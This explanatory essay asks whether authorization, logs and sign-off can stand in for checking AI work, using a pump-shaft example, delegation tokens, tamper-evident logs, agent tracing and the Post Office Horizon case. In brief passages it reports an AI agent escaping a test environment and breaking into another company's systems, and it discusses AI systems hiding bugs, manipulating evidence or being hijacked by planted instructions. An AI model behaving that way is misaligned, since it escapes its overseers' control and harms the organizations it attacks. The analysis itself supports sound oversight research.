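# Can procedural accountability replace the ability to verify AI outputs?

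## What is claimed, and what it means to check work

Procedural accountability is a set of rules that determine who may act, require a record of who did, and make someone responsible for the result. Hospitals, engineering firms and courts have long used such rules to govern experts whose work outsiders cannot judge. Now that AI systems produce expert-level work, regulators and researchers propose governing them similarly. Verification, by contrast, means finding out whether a piece of work is correct, using a test whose result depends on the facts. How far procedural accountability can replace verification is an open question.

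Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, has written a forty-page fatigue analysis of a redesigned shaft for a company that makes industrial pumps. According to the analysis, the shaft will last twenty years under normal load. Production cannot start until a manager approves the analysis, which makes her the overseer, the person formally responsible for accepting, rejecting or stopping the work. She knows pumps well, but she cannot follow the mathematics, and the engineer who used to do these calculations has retired.

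Her company has good procedures. It gave the agent permission to do this kind of analysis and no other (authorization). Its logs link each page to a model version and to the colleague who set the task (attribution). She will sign the release form before production starts (sign-off). If the shaft breaks, the company will know whom to ask, but she still doesn't know whether it will break.

Her position is becoming common. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for mixed teams of people and AI systems, describes a "validation paradox": organizations adopt AI to spare their most skilled people, but checking the output requires those people's skills. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the same problem with two cost curves. Computing power and accumulated knowledge push down the cost of automating a task, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying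 it can fall. They argue that as the gap widens, a firm can profit from deploying work that nobody has checked, because the firm keeps the gains and other people share the risk.

### What counts as a check, and what counts as an account

A test depends on the facts if its result would tend to differ had the work been wrong. Bayes' rule puts this in numbers. Take the odds that the analysis is correct, meaning the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. After the analysis passes a check,

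$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{correct})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

Suppose that nine in ten such analyses are correct, so the odds start at 9 to 1. An independent recalculation that passes every correct analysis and catches 80% of the wrong ones multiplies the odds by 1/0.2 = 5. They rise to 45 to 1, or about 98%. Now suppose the manager would sign any analysis that looks professional. Her signature passes right and wrong work at the same rate, the fraction equals one, and the odds stay at 9 to 1. (The figures are invented. The point about the fraction holds for any figures.)

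Someone other than the overseer can run the test. If an outside engineer redoes the shaft calculations, that engineer has verified the analysis, even though the manager understands it no better than before.

The standard definition of accountability comes from public administration. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens writes "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because some forums, such as ombudsmen, often cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. The consequences must be possible, but they need not occur. Publishing information is not enough under this definition, because the actor faces no questioning if no particular body examines what is published. Bovens classes permissions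 granted in advance as control, a broader category that includes accountability, so procedural accountability as defined above also includes some control that falls outside his definition of accountability.

The manager is the actor in relation to her directors, but she can also be the forum for the people who built the agent. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, gives a manager reviewing AI developers as an example of a forum. Kun notes that this role is difficult because a forum usually learns the details of a task only if whoever did it cooperates, and even professionals cannot make sense of the inner workings of much of today's AI.

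Bovens lists seven elements that make a relationship one of accountability, and none of them requires the forum to be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. The manager can question the developers, find them persuasive, approve the shaft and be wrong, and all seven elements will still be present. Bovens treats how well an arrangement works as a separate question with its own criteria. One of these is learning, meaning whether the arrangement gives people feedback that helps them improve. People can get feedback about correctness only if somebody eventually finds out what was correct.

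### Three claims of different strength

People who recommend accountability for AI work may be making any of three claims, which are easy to confuse.

1. *Replacement*: if the right person authorized the work, the records are complete and someone will answer for it, nobody needs to find out whether the shaft analysis is correct.
2. *Compensation*: accountability makes up for part of the missing verification. A company with clear responsibility and real penalties can reach a given error rate with fewer recalculations.
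3. *Addition*: accountability supplies other goods, such as someone to compensate the buyer of a broken pump, and leaves the need for checking where it was.

Compensation is an empirical claim that could turn out to be slightly or largely true. In terms of the formula, accountability might improve the starting odds, because people who expect to answer for mistakes take more care. It might also lead someone to run a check that would otherwise not happen. Replacement is a much stronger claim, because procedure alone would have to make the starting odds so good that a check could add nothing worth having.

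*Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that accountability is needed in addition to verification. According to the paper, even an AI system that verified its own outputs perfectly would establish only that they were correct, and high-stakes uses would still need a person who understands the content and accepts responsibility for using it. The pump manager does not qualify, because this person must understand the content.

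*Research with AI Agents* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that "only those who are actually able to check can bear responsibility." This is too strong as a description of institutions, because people do bear responsibility for things they could not check. In the hierarchical accountability Bovens describes, a minister answers for everything the ministry does, including work handled by many other people. The claim works better as a warning about the limits of such responsibility, since a minister's resignation does not repair the policy.

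People seldom argue outright that procedural accountability can replace the ability to verify. Replacement is more likely to happen in practice, when reviewers stop checking but keep signing. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, points out that Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, assumes that reviewers can scrutinize what they approve. Naito writes this condition as $V \times L \le C$, where $V$ is the number of items to review, $L$ is the reviewer's time per item and $C$ is the reviewer time available. A reviewer with 15 hours a week and ten analyses that need six hours each can cover a quarter of the load. When the load stays above capacity, review becomes nominal, and an institution that keeps approving items is acting as if procedure could replace verification. Naito's argument concerns institutions that accept submissions from anyone, such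 as patent offices and journals. The pump manager's problem is different and arguably worse, because extra hours would not help her.

### When the error comes to light

How much accountability can do also depends on when, if ever, anyone notices a mistake.

Some errors can be detected now. If the agent mixed up two units of force, a colleague with a spreadsheet or a week of tests on a rig will reveal the mistake. For errors like this, accountability can help by getting someone to do the check.

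Other errors surface later. If the shafts start cracking in year six, the forum can judge the approval against what happened. Bovens calls accountability retrospective by nature, but adds that many actors anticipate a bad verdict and adjust beforehand. For that to help, the error has to be discovered while the people responsible can still face consequences, and preferably while someone can still repair the damage. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues that a mistake in research on making AI systems more capable may ruin a training run, after which the team tries again, but a mistake in the argument that a powerful system will not cause a catastrophe may leave no chance to try again.

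Some errors may never come to light. Suppose the same analysis wrongly rejected a cheaper alloy as unsafe. The company would never build the shaft from it, so nobody would discover the mistake. Whole fields have this problem. The research organization Ought, in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), lists long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research as tasks where outcome data range from expensive to impossible to get. Carlsmith separates research that people judge by a single number, research they judge by experiment or formal proof, and conceptual research. People can judge conceptual research only by thinking about it, and they have a much weaker record of agreeing on it. Research on the safety of advanced AI is partly conceptual, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) notes that even the experiments in this field measure proxies for the property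 that matters.

Where errors never surface, people most want something to compensate for missing checks, but a forum has the least evidence to work with. It can ask whether the manager followed the procedure, but not why the rejected alloy would have held, because nobody knows that it would have. Her safest course is then to keep her paperwork in order, whether or not that improves the pumps. Bovens warns of a related effect in government, where heavy emphasis on integrity controls can produce a "proceduralism" that makes organizations less reflective and less effective.

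### Evidence about the process

A defender of procedures can reasonably reply that nobody checks everything directly. Most people believe what a physics textbook says because of who wrote it and how the publisher vetted it, and they are usually right to. The defender could argue that this is trust in procedure.

Carlsmith's essay distinguishes two ways to evaluate whether an output $O$, produced by some process $P$, has a property $X$, such as being accurate. Output-focused evaluation examines $O$, and process-focused evaluation examines $P$. For a textbook on string theory, output-focused evaluation means reading it and trying to follow the claims, while process-focused evaluation means looking at the professors' reputations and the peer review.

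Most real judgements combine evidence from the output with beliefs about the process that produced it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective hears a detailed, consistent alibi from a man called Bob. The alibi is good evidence only because the detective also believes that Bob could not invent so consistent a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would prove very little. In another example, an employer reviews an employee's code well enough to catch innocent mistakes but would miss bugs hidden on purpose. The review can still work if the employer has separate grounds for thinking that the employee is not hiding any.

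For AI systems, Carlsmith looks to two kinds of process evidence. The first is evidence about how a system's behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they cannot. If people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a system on level 1, test it on level 2, and use the result to estimate its reliability on level 3. The second is transparency, meaning methods for finding out what goes on inside the system, including whether it is trying to deceive. Both matter more as people become less able to check outputs directly. A system that deliberately manipulates the evidence could make the first kind unreliable, and perhaps the second.

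Ought uses "supervising process" in a more specific sense, to mean checking that each step of the reasoning is the right step. Its example is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no record of earlier launches of the same telescope, but they expected it to unfold correctly because its deployment followed a well-understood plan using well-understood parts.

All of this is meant to produce evidence that the work is right, whereas a record of authority shows who assigned the work and under what permission. The log showing that a colleague assigned the shaft analysis on a Tuesday, under a valid permission, would be the same if the analysis were wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives a working example from its author's website. Every change that an AI agent proposes arrives in a validated format, and the agent cannot publish anything or write to the live database. The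 arrangement limits what the agent can do but, in the book's words, "provides no evidence that the proposed change is correct."

The line is not perfectly sharp. A credential, which certifies that someone once passed a test of competence, is both a procedural fact and evidence about the process. That evidence is only as strong as the link between the test and the work. Attribution can also help indirectly. If the manager knows which model version wrote the analysis, she can look up how that version did on shafts that someone later tested. The evidence then comes from those tests, and the log only identifies which results to look up.

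### The institutional case at its best

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) make the best recent case for relying on institutions. They reject the demand that nobody deploy an AI system in a sensitive field until researchers can explain its internal workings. They argue that societies have never asked this of human experts. A hospital lets a surgeon operate without a theory of how she thinks. It relies on her training, examinations and supervised practice, a professional register, monitoring of her results, liability and appeal, and a procedure for taking her licence away. They want a similar regime for AI, applied to each use of a model rather than to the model in general, because a model that does well on one task can fail on a similar one. In a field experiment they cite, consultants using AI were 19 percentage points less likely than those without it to solve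 one complex managerial problem correctly, although AI improved their work on many other tasks.

Verification Coverage is a proposed profile for reporting whether such a regime exists. It has six parts, each scored 1 if present and sufficiently documented and 0 if not.

| Part | Question | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much real use falls inside the authorized domain? | Share of logged queries within the declared scope |
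| Verifier strength | Can someone check the outputs, and does the checking hold up as the model nears the overseer's ability? | A check for each output, and data on evaluators' accuracy as the gap in ability changes |
| Monitoring maturity | Does anyone detect failures and drift after release? | A statistically valid surveillance plan |
| Accountability clarity | Is a named actor responsible? | An identifiable party in the deployment record |
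| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | A documented appeal path, with response times and outcomes |
| Revocation readiness | Do triggers for withdrawal exist in advance? | Set thresholds, a named decision-maker, time to action |

The rule for combining the scores matters most for the question of replacement. For a deployment $d$ with scores $v_1(d), \dots, v_6(d)$,

$$\mathrm{VC}_{\min}(d) = \min_i v_i(d).$$

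The pump company would score 1 on five of the six parts. It uses the agent only for shafts, tracks returned pumps, names the manager as responsible, hears customers' complaints and has a rule for switching the agent off. It would score 0 on the remaining part because nobody can check the analyses. In the order of the table, the profile is (1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1). An equally weighted average would be 5/6, or about 0.83, which looks respectable, but the minimum is 0, and authorization is withheld if any required part scores 0.

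This defence of institutions calls the six properties "non-compensable" in high-stakes fields, so accountability can neither replace checks nor make up for checks that fall below the threshold. Its survey of existing regimes rates American criminal justice high on accountability, since a named judge decides, but low on verifier strength, since courts have admitted proprietary scores of a defendant's risk of reoffending. In a later study, one such tool, COMPAS, did no better than a simple model with two inputs.

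*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, reaches a similar conclusion through contracts. It makes delegation conditional on someone being able to verify the outcome precisely. If a task is too hard to verify, the system should split it into smaller tasks until each can be verified with the checks available. A delegator without the expertise can hand the checking to a trusted third party. The framework does allow something like compensation, since a trusted agent needs less monitoring, but that trust depends on a verifiable record of past work.

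Konrad and colleagues' position paper has no data showing that deployments with a full profile go wrong less often. Their rule also has two weaknesses. Institutional checks can count toward verifier strength alongside formal and empirical ones, so a review panel might score 1 for verifier strength without testing much. And when a field has no plausible verifier, the rule bars autonomous use with serious consequences but still permits "decision support under a named accountable human".

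That describes the pump manager. The agent may not release the shaft itself, but it may advise her, and she may release it. If she signs whatever it recommends, the same shafts are released as if the agent had decided alone. In the medical guidance that Konrad and colleagues cite, the US Food and Drug Administration closes this gap by also asking whether decision-support software lets health professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The shaft analysis would fail that test, because the manager has nothing else to rely on.

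## Recording who authorized an action and who carried it out

Suppose the manager releases the shaft and the pump company lets its AI agent order the steel. A buyer in purchasing permits the agent to spend up to £20,000 with one forge before Friday. The agent takes the shaft's diameter from its own fatigue analysis and orders 400 blanks through the forge's online form. The analysis underestimated the load, so the diameter is too small, but nobody at either company knows that yet.

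*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) divides a delegated act like this into seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint (a point where someone can still stop it), validation, recovery and contestation (a way to challenge it). The company could keep excellent records of the first three and still receive 400 useless blanks.

### Granting a limited permission

Many websites handle delegated permission with the OAuth 2.0 protocol. When a user lets a calendar application read her airline bookings, the application receives a token, a piece of data that the airline's server accepts as proof of permission. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends this scheme to AI agents using three tokens.

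1. The *user's ID token* identifies the buyer. An identity provider, the service that handles her login, issues it.
2. The *agent-ID token* identifies the agent and can list its capabilities and known limitations.
3. The *delegation token* states what the agent may do and until when. The buyer signs it cryptographically, and it contains references to the other two tokens, so nobody can attach it to a different person or agent.

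The buyer logs in, registers the agent with the identity provider and signs the delegation token. Before accepting the order, the forge's server checks the signature, the expiry date and the spending limit. It can also check whether the buyer has revoked the permission.

If everything is in order, the forge has good evidence that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for this buyer, and that the order falls within her permission. But the token proves only that someone with the buyer's signing key granted the permission, so a thief with a copy of the key could produce an identical token.

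South and colleagues distinguish resource scoping, which limits the files, accounts and tools an agent can use, from task scoping, which limits what it may do with them. Formal permission languages handle resources well because someone can list them, and ordinary software can enforce the list even if an attacker has tricked the AI model. They handle open-ended tasks badly. It is easy to write a rule that lets an agent spend up to £20,000 at one forge. A rule requiring the right diameter could have stopped the bad order, but someone would have had to know the right diameter to write it, and the rule would then have been a check on the work itself.

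People can describe tasks more easily in plain language, but South and colleagues consider it too ambiguous to enforce on its own. They suggest that a language model translate the user's instructions into formal rules, which the user then reviews and corrects. That gives the buyer another AI output to check, although a list of permitted suppliers is much easier to check than a fatigue analysis. Asking her to approve each risky step instead leads to "prompt fatigue", where users grant permissions without looking.

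However, a permission can sometimes lead to a check. In one of South and colleagues' examples, a doctor uses a text-only agent to suggest diagnoses. The agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials, so the portal treats it as able to review everything, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent cannot process the video, and the doctor overlooks its standard caveat about unused information. Had the agent's token listed this limitation, the portal could have prompted a person to watch the video, though the token itself would not have made the diagnosis correct.

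Permissions get harder to follow when one agent passes work to another. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that OAuth 2.0 assumes a person who consents at the time and a single step of delegation. Companies that use it unmodified for agents tend either to let the agent reuse the person's own token, which makes its actions look like the person's, or to give it a broad permanent key. In both cases, an action can no longer be traced to a specific permission. No standard format yet exists for recording a chain of delegations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on.

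Revocation has the same difficulty. If the buyer withdraws her permission, it may be unclear what happens to a second agent that her agent had asked to arrange delivery. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes one answer, a system called VERA that treats delegations as links in a graph. Cutting a link removes the access that depended on it, but an agent shared by several people keeps working as long as one independent chain of permission remains. Revocation only affects future actions, so if the forge has already cut the steel, the company still owns 400 blanks.

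### The authority to stop an agent

In September 2026 Microsoft opened a public consultation on a draft code of conduct for its own models, announced in *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). According to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026), the 37-page draft aims to keep people in meaningful control of advanced AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

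*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reported that Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

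In October, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella argued that companies should treat an advanced AI model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. He also said that an authorized person should always be able to stop the model in the middle of a task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, 2026).

This would help the pump company if its agent tried to spend £200,000 or kept ordering after the buyer told it to stop. Someone could notice either problem without understanding metal fatigue. With the undersized blanks, however, the agent broke no rule and would have stopped at once if asked, but nobody had a reason to ask. A right to stop a task prevents an error only when the person who holds it can recognize the error or hears about it from someone who can.

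Nadella's comparison with insiders is useful here because companies reserve the right to dismiss powerful employees and also have someone else check their work, for example by counting the cash.

### Keeping a log that nobody can quietly edit

Once the agent has acted, the company needs a record that will convince even people who suspect the company of changing it. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that sits between an agent and the computer it runs on. PunkGo blocks any action outside the agent's declared limits, can hold risky actions until a person approves them, and records the actions it controls.

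The record uses a Merkle tree, a structure that already protects the certificates behind secure websites. The program computes a hash of each log entry, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the entry. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and continues until one fingerprint remains, called the root. Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of $n$ entries, the company needs to supply only one neighbouring fingerprint for each level of the tree:

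$$\text{proof size} \approx 32 \text{ bytes} \times \lceil \log_2 n \rceil.$$

For 10,000 entries that comes to 14 levels, or 448 bytes, which is the size Zhang measured. Anyone who kept yesterday's root can also confirm that today's log adds to yesterday's without changing the earlier entries. The program added about 1.3 milliseconds to a typical action, so the delay is not much of an objection.

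PunkGo prevents an untrusted agent from altering the log, but it does not defend against someone with full administrative access to the computer. Such a person can stop the program, edit the stored entries and build a new tree with a new, consistent root. Zhang suggests specialized hardware and depositing copies of the root with outsiders, but has built neither. In a dispute between the pump company and a customer, the company's own administrators have administrative access, so the customer would want somebody else to have kept the roots.

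A tamper-evident log protects an entry only after the program writes it, so the entry may already be false. In PunkGo, whoever submits an action supplies some of its details, such as the size of an output. For the steel order, an intact log would prove that the agent sent the forge a certain diameter at a certain time, but not that the diameter was right.

Companies may also delete logs before anyone needs them. Zhang notes that Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the Act's high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest. If shafts start cracking in year six, a company that kept its logs for only the minimum period will have deleted them more than five years earlier.

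### Tracing an agent back to an account

Delegation tokens and internal logs help if the agent's owner uses them. Suppose instead that the forge receives hundreds of fraudulent orders from an agent that presents no token. The forge can't tell who is behind them. The vendor, the company that hosts the agent's language model, can see which account is paying for the model but not what the agent does with the answers.

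In 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in one of its evaluations. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the source of the attack became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

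Chocron and colleagues propose a protocol for quickly tracing an agent to a vendor account. An authorized body, such as a police unit or a platform's abuse team, places a hidden marker (a canary) in something the agent will read. It notes the time and asks vendors to search their logs for the marker in a narrow window around that time. A vendor that finds the marker can identify the session and the account it belongs to.

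If the agent's owner is not trying to hide, the marker can be a made-up reference number. In that case, searching for the exact string recovered every marker that reached the model. Not every marker did, because agents often strip or summarize web pages before the model sees them.

An owner who wants to hide can have another program reword everything first, which destroys reference numbers. For these cases the protocol uses properties of the content, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a page. The investigating body secretly picks a set $K$ of $k$ properties from a longer list and works them into the text. The vendor runs a classifier that detects a set $F$ of properties in each session, and reports a match when

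$$|F \cap K| \ge m.$$

A higher threshold $m$ produces fewer false matches but misses more of the marked sessions. Chocron and colleagues tested the scheme on simulated conversations, web pages and an AI agent solving hacking exercises. They measured the following rates with five planted properties.

| Setting | Threshold $m$ | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewording | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake |
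|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In the targeted attack, the owner knows the full list of properties and rewrites every one it finds. This works well in conversations, at least with five properties, because each property appears in only a few places. In a separate test with nine properties, rewriting cut detection from 100% to 84.7%, but it also doubled the length of the messages and lost over a quarter of the names and numbers in them. An owner can also discard every input that might contain a marker, but without knowing which properties the investigators chose, it would have to discard 84% of unmarked conversations at one strict setting.

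Even a low false-match rate can flag many innocent conversations. Suppose 10,000 conversations are active during the search window and one of them belongs to the agent. The measured false-match rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 innocent matches alongside the right one. At the strict setting just mentioned, with nine properties and a threshold of six, the measured rate falls to 0.2%, or about 20 innocent matches, but the chance of finding the right session also falls, to 79%. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the output as a ranked list for people to investigate and recommend a review before anyone acts on it.

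The false-match rate for hacking exercises is also rough, because it comes from only 150 sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made detection look better than it is.

The protocol depends on an honest vendor and does not cover agents whose owners run the model on their own machines. When it succeeds, it identifies an account. Investigators still have to find out who was using the account, and whether that person meant harm, made a mistake, or lost control of the agent to someone who had planted instructions on a web page. The trace would help the forge know whom to call, but it would not help decide whether a disputed order was wrong.

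### Letting someone challenge the action

The pump company's blanks arrive, and a customer's engineer notices that they look thin. She may be unable to do anything about it, because she never gave the agent permission, has no access to its logs, and may not know that an agent placed the order.

Shi and DiFranzo examined how much the public can learn about this part of the path by coding how clearly 63 public documents about AI agents described various functions. The documents were 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks.

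| Function | Clearly visible | Partly visible | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tools | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Records of what the agent did (traces) | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Way to undo or repair the effects (recovery) | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Way to challenge the action (contestability) | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

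(In three rows, Shi and DiFranzo judged the function not applicable to one document.)

The coding rules required a checkpoint to come before the consequential action and counted a general promise of human oversight as partial. Asking the same model again did not automatically count as independent validation. Repeating a failed task did not count as recovery, because it cannot undo effects such as an email already sent. A feedback form counted as partial unless someone had to review the complaint. The only clear case of contestability came from a general framework for designing AI that people can challenge, which did not describe a working agent.

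These counts measure what a reader can reconstruct from public documents, not what deployed systems contain. A company may have excellent appeal procedures that its engineers never mention in a paper about tool use, and refunds are outside the scope of most research papers. Shi and DiFranzo also chose technically detailed documents rather than a representative sample, and one person did the coding. The high numbers in the "partly visible" column could reflect real controls that were thinly described or vague language about controls that don't exist, and readers can't tell which from the audit.

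This evidence does support the narrower conclusion that outsiders can learn much more about how agents act and leave traces than about who can stop, check or reverse what they do. Shi and DiFranzo worry that detailed traces will therefore substitute for accountability, leaving users to find and prove errors when it is too late to stop them. Thirty of the documents clearly acknowledged effects on third parties, but they rarely gave those people a way to object.

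To challenge the steel order, the customer's engineer would need its reference number, the name of someone obliged to review her complaint, and some prospect of a remedy. The reviewer would also need a way to check whether the diameter is wrong. If the reviewer only confirms that the agent had permission and that the log is intact, the engineer's complaint will fail even though she is right.

### The Post Office Horizon case

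The British Post Office had named users, detailed transaction logs and clear rules about who was responsible for losses, and it used these records and rules to get hundreds of innocent people convicted.

From 1999 the Post Office equipped its branches with Horizon, an accounting system that the computer company Fujitsu supplied and maintained. Self-employed operators called subpostmasters ran most branches. Staff logged in under individual user names, and Horizon calculated how much cash the branch should hold. The subpostmasters' contract made them liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but in practice, if the till held less than Horizon's figure, the Post Office demanded that they repay the shortfall without first establishing its cause.

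Some shortfalls existed only in the software. In 2015 the subpostmistress at Dalmellington, in Scotland, recorded a transfer of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not respond properly, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. The accounts then showed a shortfall of £24,000. Her user name was on every entry, and she had pressed the key, but no money was missing.

In another case, the log was wrong about who had acted. After a connection failed at the Lepton branch in Yorkshire in 2012, Horizon automatically reversed a customer's bill payment, but the data that Post Office staff normally consulted suggested that the subpostmaster had done it. With Fujitsu's help, Post Office security analyst Helen Rose established what had happened. She warned in a 2013 internal report that people could misread the same kind of data in prosecutions.

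Subpostmasters could call a helpline, but they had no access to Fujitsu's records of known faults. Many later testified that the helpline told them nobody else was having problems. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, watched a shortfall double while she followed the helpline's instructions. The Post Office's own investigator reported finding no evidence of theft, but the Post Office still charged her with it, then dropped the charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting.

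Between 1999 and 2015, courts across the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself. For most of this period, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held that evidence. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and found that the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof. It had treated a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as a real loss and left the accused to show that no loss had occurred.

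The formula for weighing a check shows why the records were such poor evidence. Suppose an investigator is deciding whether a subpostmaster took money or the software made an error. The investigator would expect to see a shortfall under the subpostmaster's user name in either case, so the fraction is close to one and the record hardly helps to choose between the explanations. To tell them apart, someone would have to compare Horizon's figures with an independent record of the transactions, or look for known faults that matched the shortfall.

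That happened on a large scale only when 555 claimants, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, sued the Post Office. Independent computer experts examined Fujitsu's fault records. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years.

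The public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or at least should have known that the original version of Horizon could produce errors. The Post Office nevertheless maintained that the data were always accurate. The inquiry also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of what happened.

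The Post Office placed responsibility on subpostmasters, the people least able to inspect the Horizon system. They faced questions, judgement and severe consequences, which fully met Bovens's definition of accountability but gave them no means of finding the faults. Post Office managers and Fujitsu had much better access to the evidence, but for years nobody held them to account. In May 2024, almost 25 years after the first branches began using Horizon, Parliament passed a law quashing most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

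## When responsibility gives someone a reason to check

The subpostmasters had good reason to look for faults in Horizon, but no means of finding them. A small model shows that a penalty can achieve a lot when the person facing it can check the work, but little when she can't. The model and its numbers are illustrative.

### What a check is worth to the signer

Suppose someone has to sign off a piece of work that is wrong with probability $q$. She can check it first, at a cost of $c$. If the work is wrong, her check catches the error with probability $d$. If an error gets past her, there is a probability $r$ that it later comes to light and somebody traces it to her, and she then pays a sanction $S$. Signing without a check therefore costs her $q \cdot r \cdot S$ on average. A check removes the fraction $d$ of that loss, so she gains by checking when

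$$q \cdot d \cdot r \cdot S > c.$$

If 5% of the work is wrong, half of the missed errors are traced to her, and the sanction is $1,000,000, her expected loss without a check is $25,000.

| Chance that her check catches an error ($d$) | Value of the check to her | Expected loss that remains | Work released with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $20,000 | $5,000 | 1% |
| 0.02 | $500 | $24,500 | 4.9% |
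| 0 | $0 | $25,000 | 5% |

A specialist with $d = 0.8$ would find a $5,000 check worth buying. The pump manager cannot follow the mathematics, so she is near the bottom of the table, at $d = 0.02$, and would be wasting her money. The sanction would have to reach $10 million before a $5,000 check was worth buying for her, and she would still miss 98% of the errors.

A signer who can't judge the work instead compares her fee with the expected loss of $25,000, and signs if the fee is higher. Doubling the sanction raises the fee she requires to $50,000. She may also buy insurance or refuse to sign, but none of these responses changes the shaft.

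She may also hire help, and the sanction can give her a reason to. Suppose an outside engineer charges $8,000 and catches 80% of errors, saving her $20,000 in expected sanctions. If the sanction were below $400,000, he would cost more than he saved her, so here a higher sanction leads to a better check. But this works only if a competent engineer is available and she can recognize one. If she gives the job to another AI system, someone has to verify that system's answer too, and Naito argues that this chain has to end with a human reviewer.

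The effort and expense of checking matter as much as the sanction. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes studies in which people engaged more with checking AI output when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient. According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), an AI tool can pay for itself even if people review everything it produces, as long as checking is much cheaper than producing the output, as it is when the tool copies fields out of documents. The tool doesn't pay for itself where checking costs nearly as much as making the decision. Catalini and colleagues add that slow feedback and scarce experts raise the cost of checking, so a check can be technically possible but not worth paying for.

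### When errors become rare

Suppose the AI system improves until only one analysis in a thousand is wrong. The value of the specialist's check falls from $20,000 to $400. The sanction hasn't changed, but she has much less reason to check.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a small version of this effect with an AI reviewer. The reviewer checked AI-written drafts against company accounts one line at a time, and nine lookups covered every line. In 96% of reviews, it made either no lookups or all nine, switching from one to the other at an error rate between 2% and 5%. It rarely checked only some of the lines, even though a single lookup caught 32% of the defective drafts and three caught 48%.

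Human inspectors also miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, as Naito points out, so $d$ can fall along with $q$. If the specialist now catches 40% of errors instead of 80%, her check is worth $200.

Paying reviewers for accuracy does not solve this. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study a reviewer who can either work hard at correcting an AI system's output or pass it on unchanged. If her pay rises linearly with the number of correct results, the expected payment needed to keep her working grows at least in proportion to $1/q$. For more elaborate pay rules, the lower bound on that payment grows more slowly, but still without limit as errors become rare. The result also covers spot checks on ordinary items, because a reviewer who did nothing will nearly always pass them if the AI system is nearly always right.

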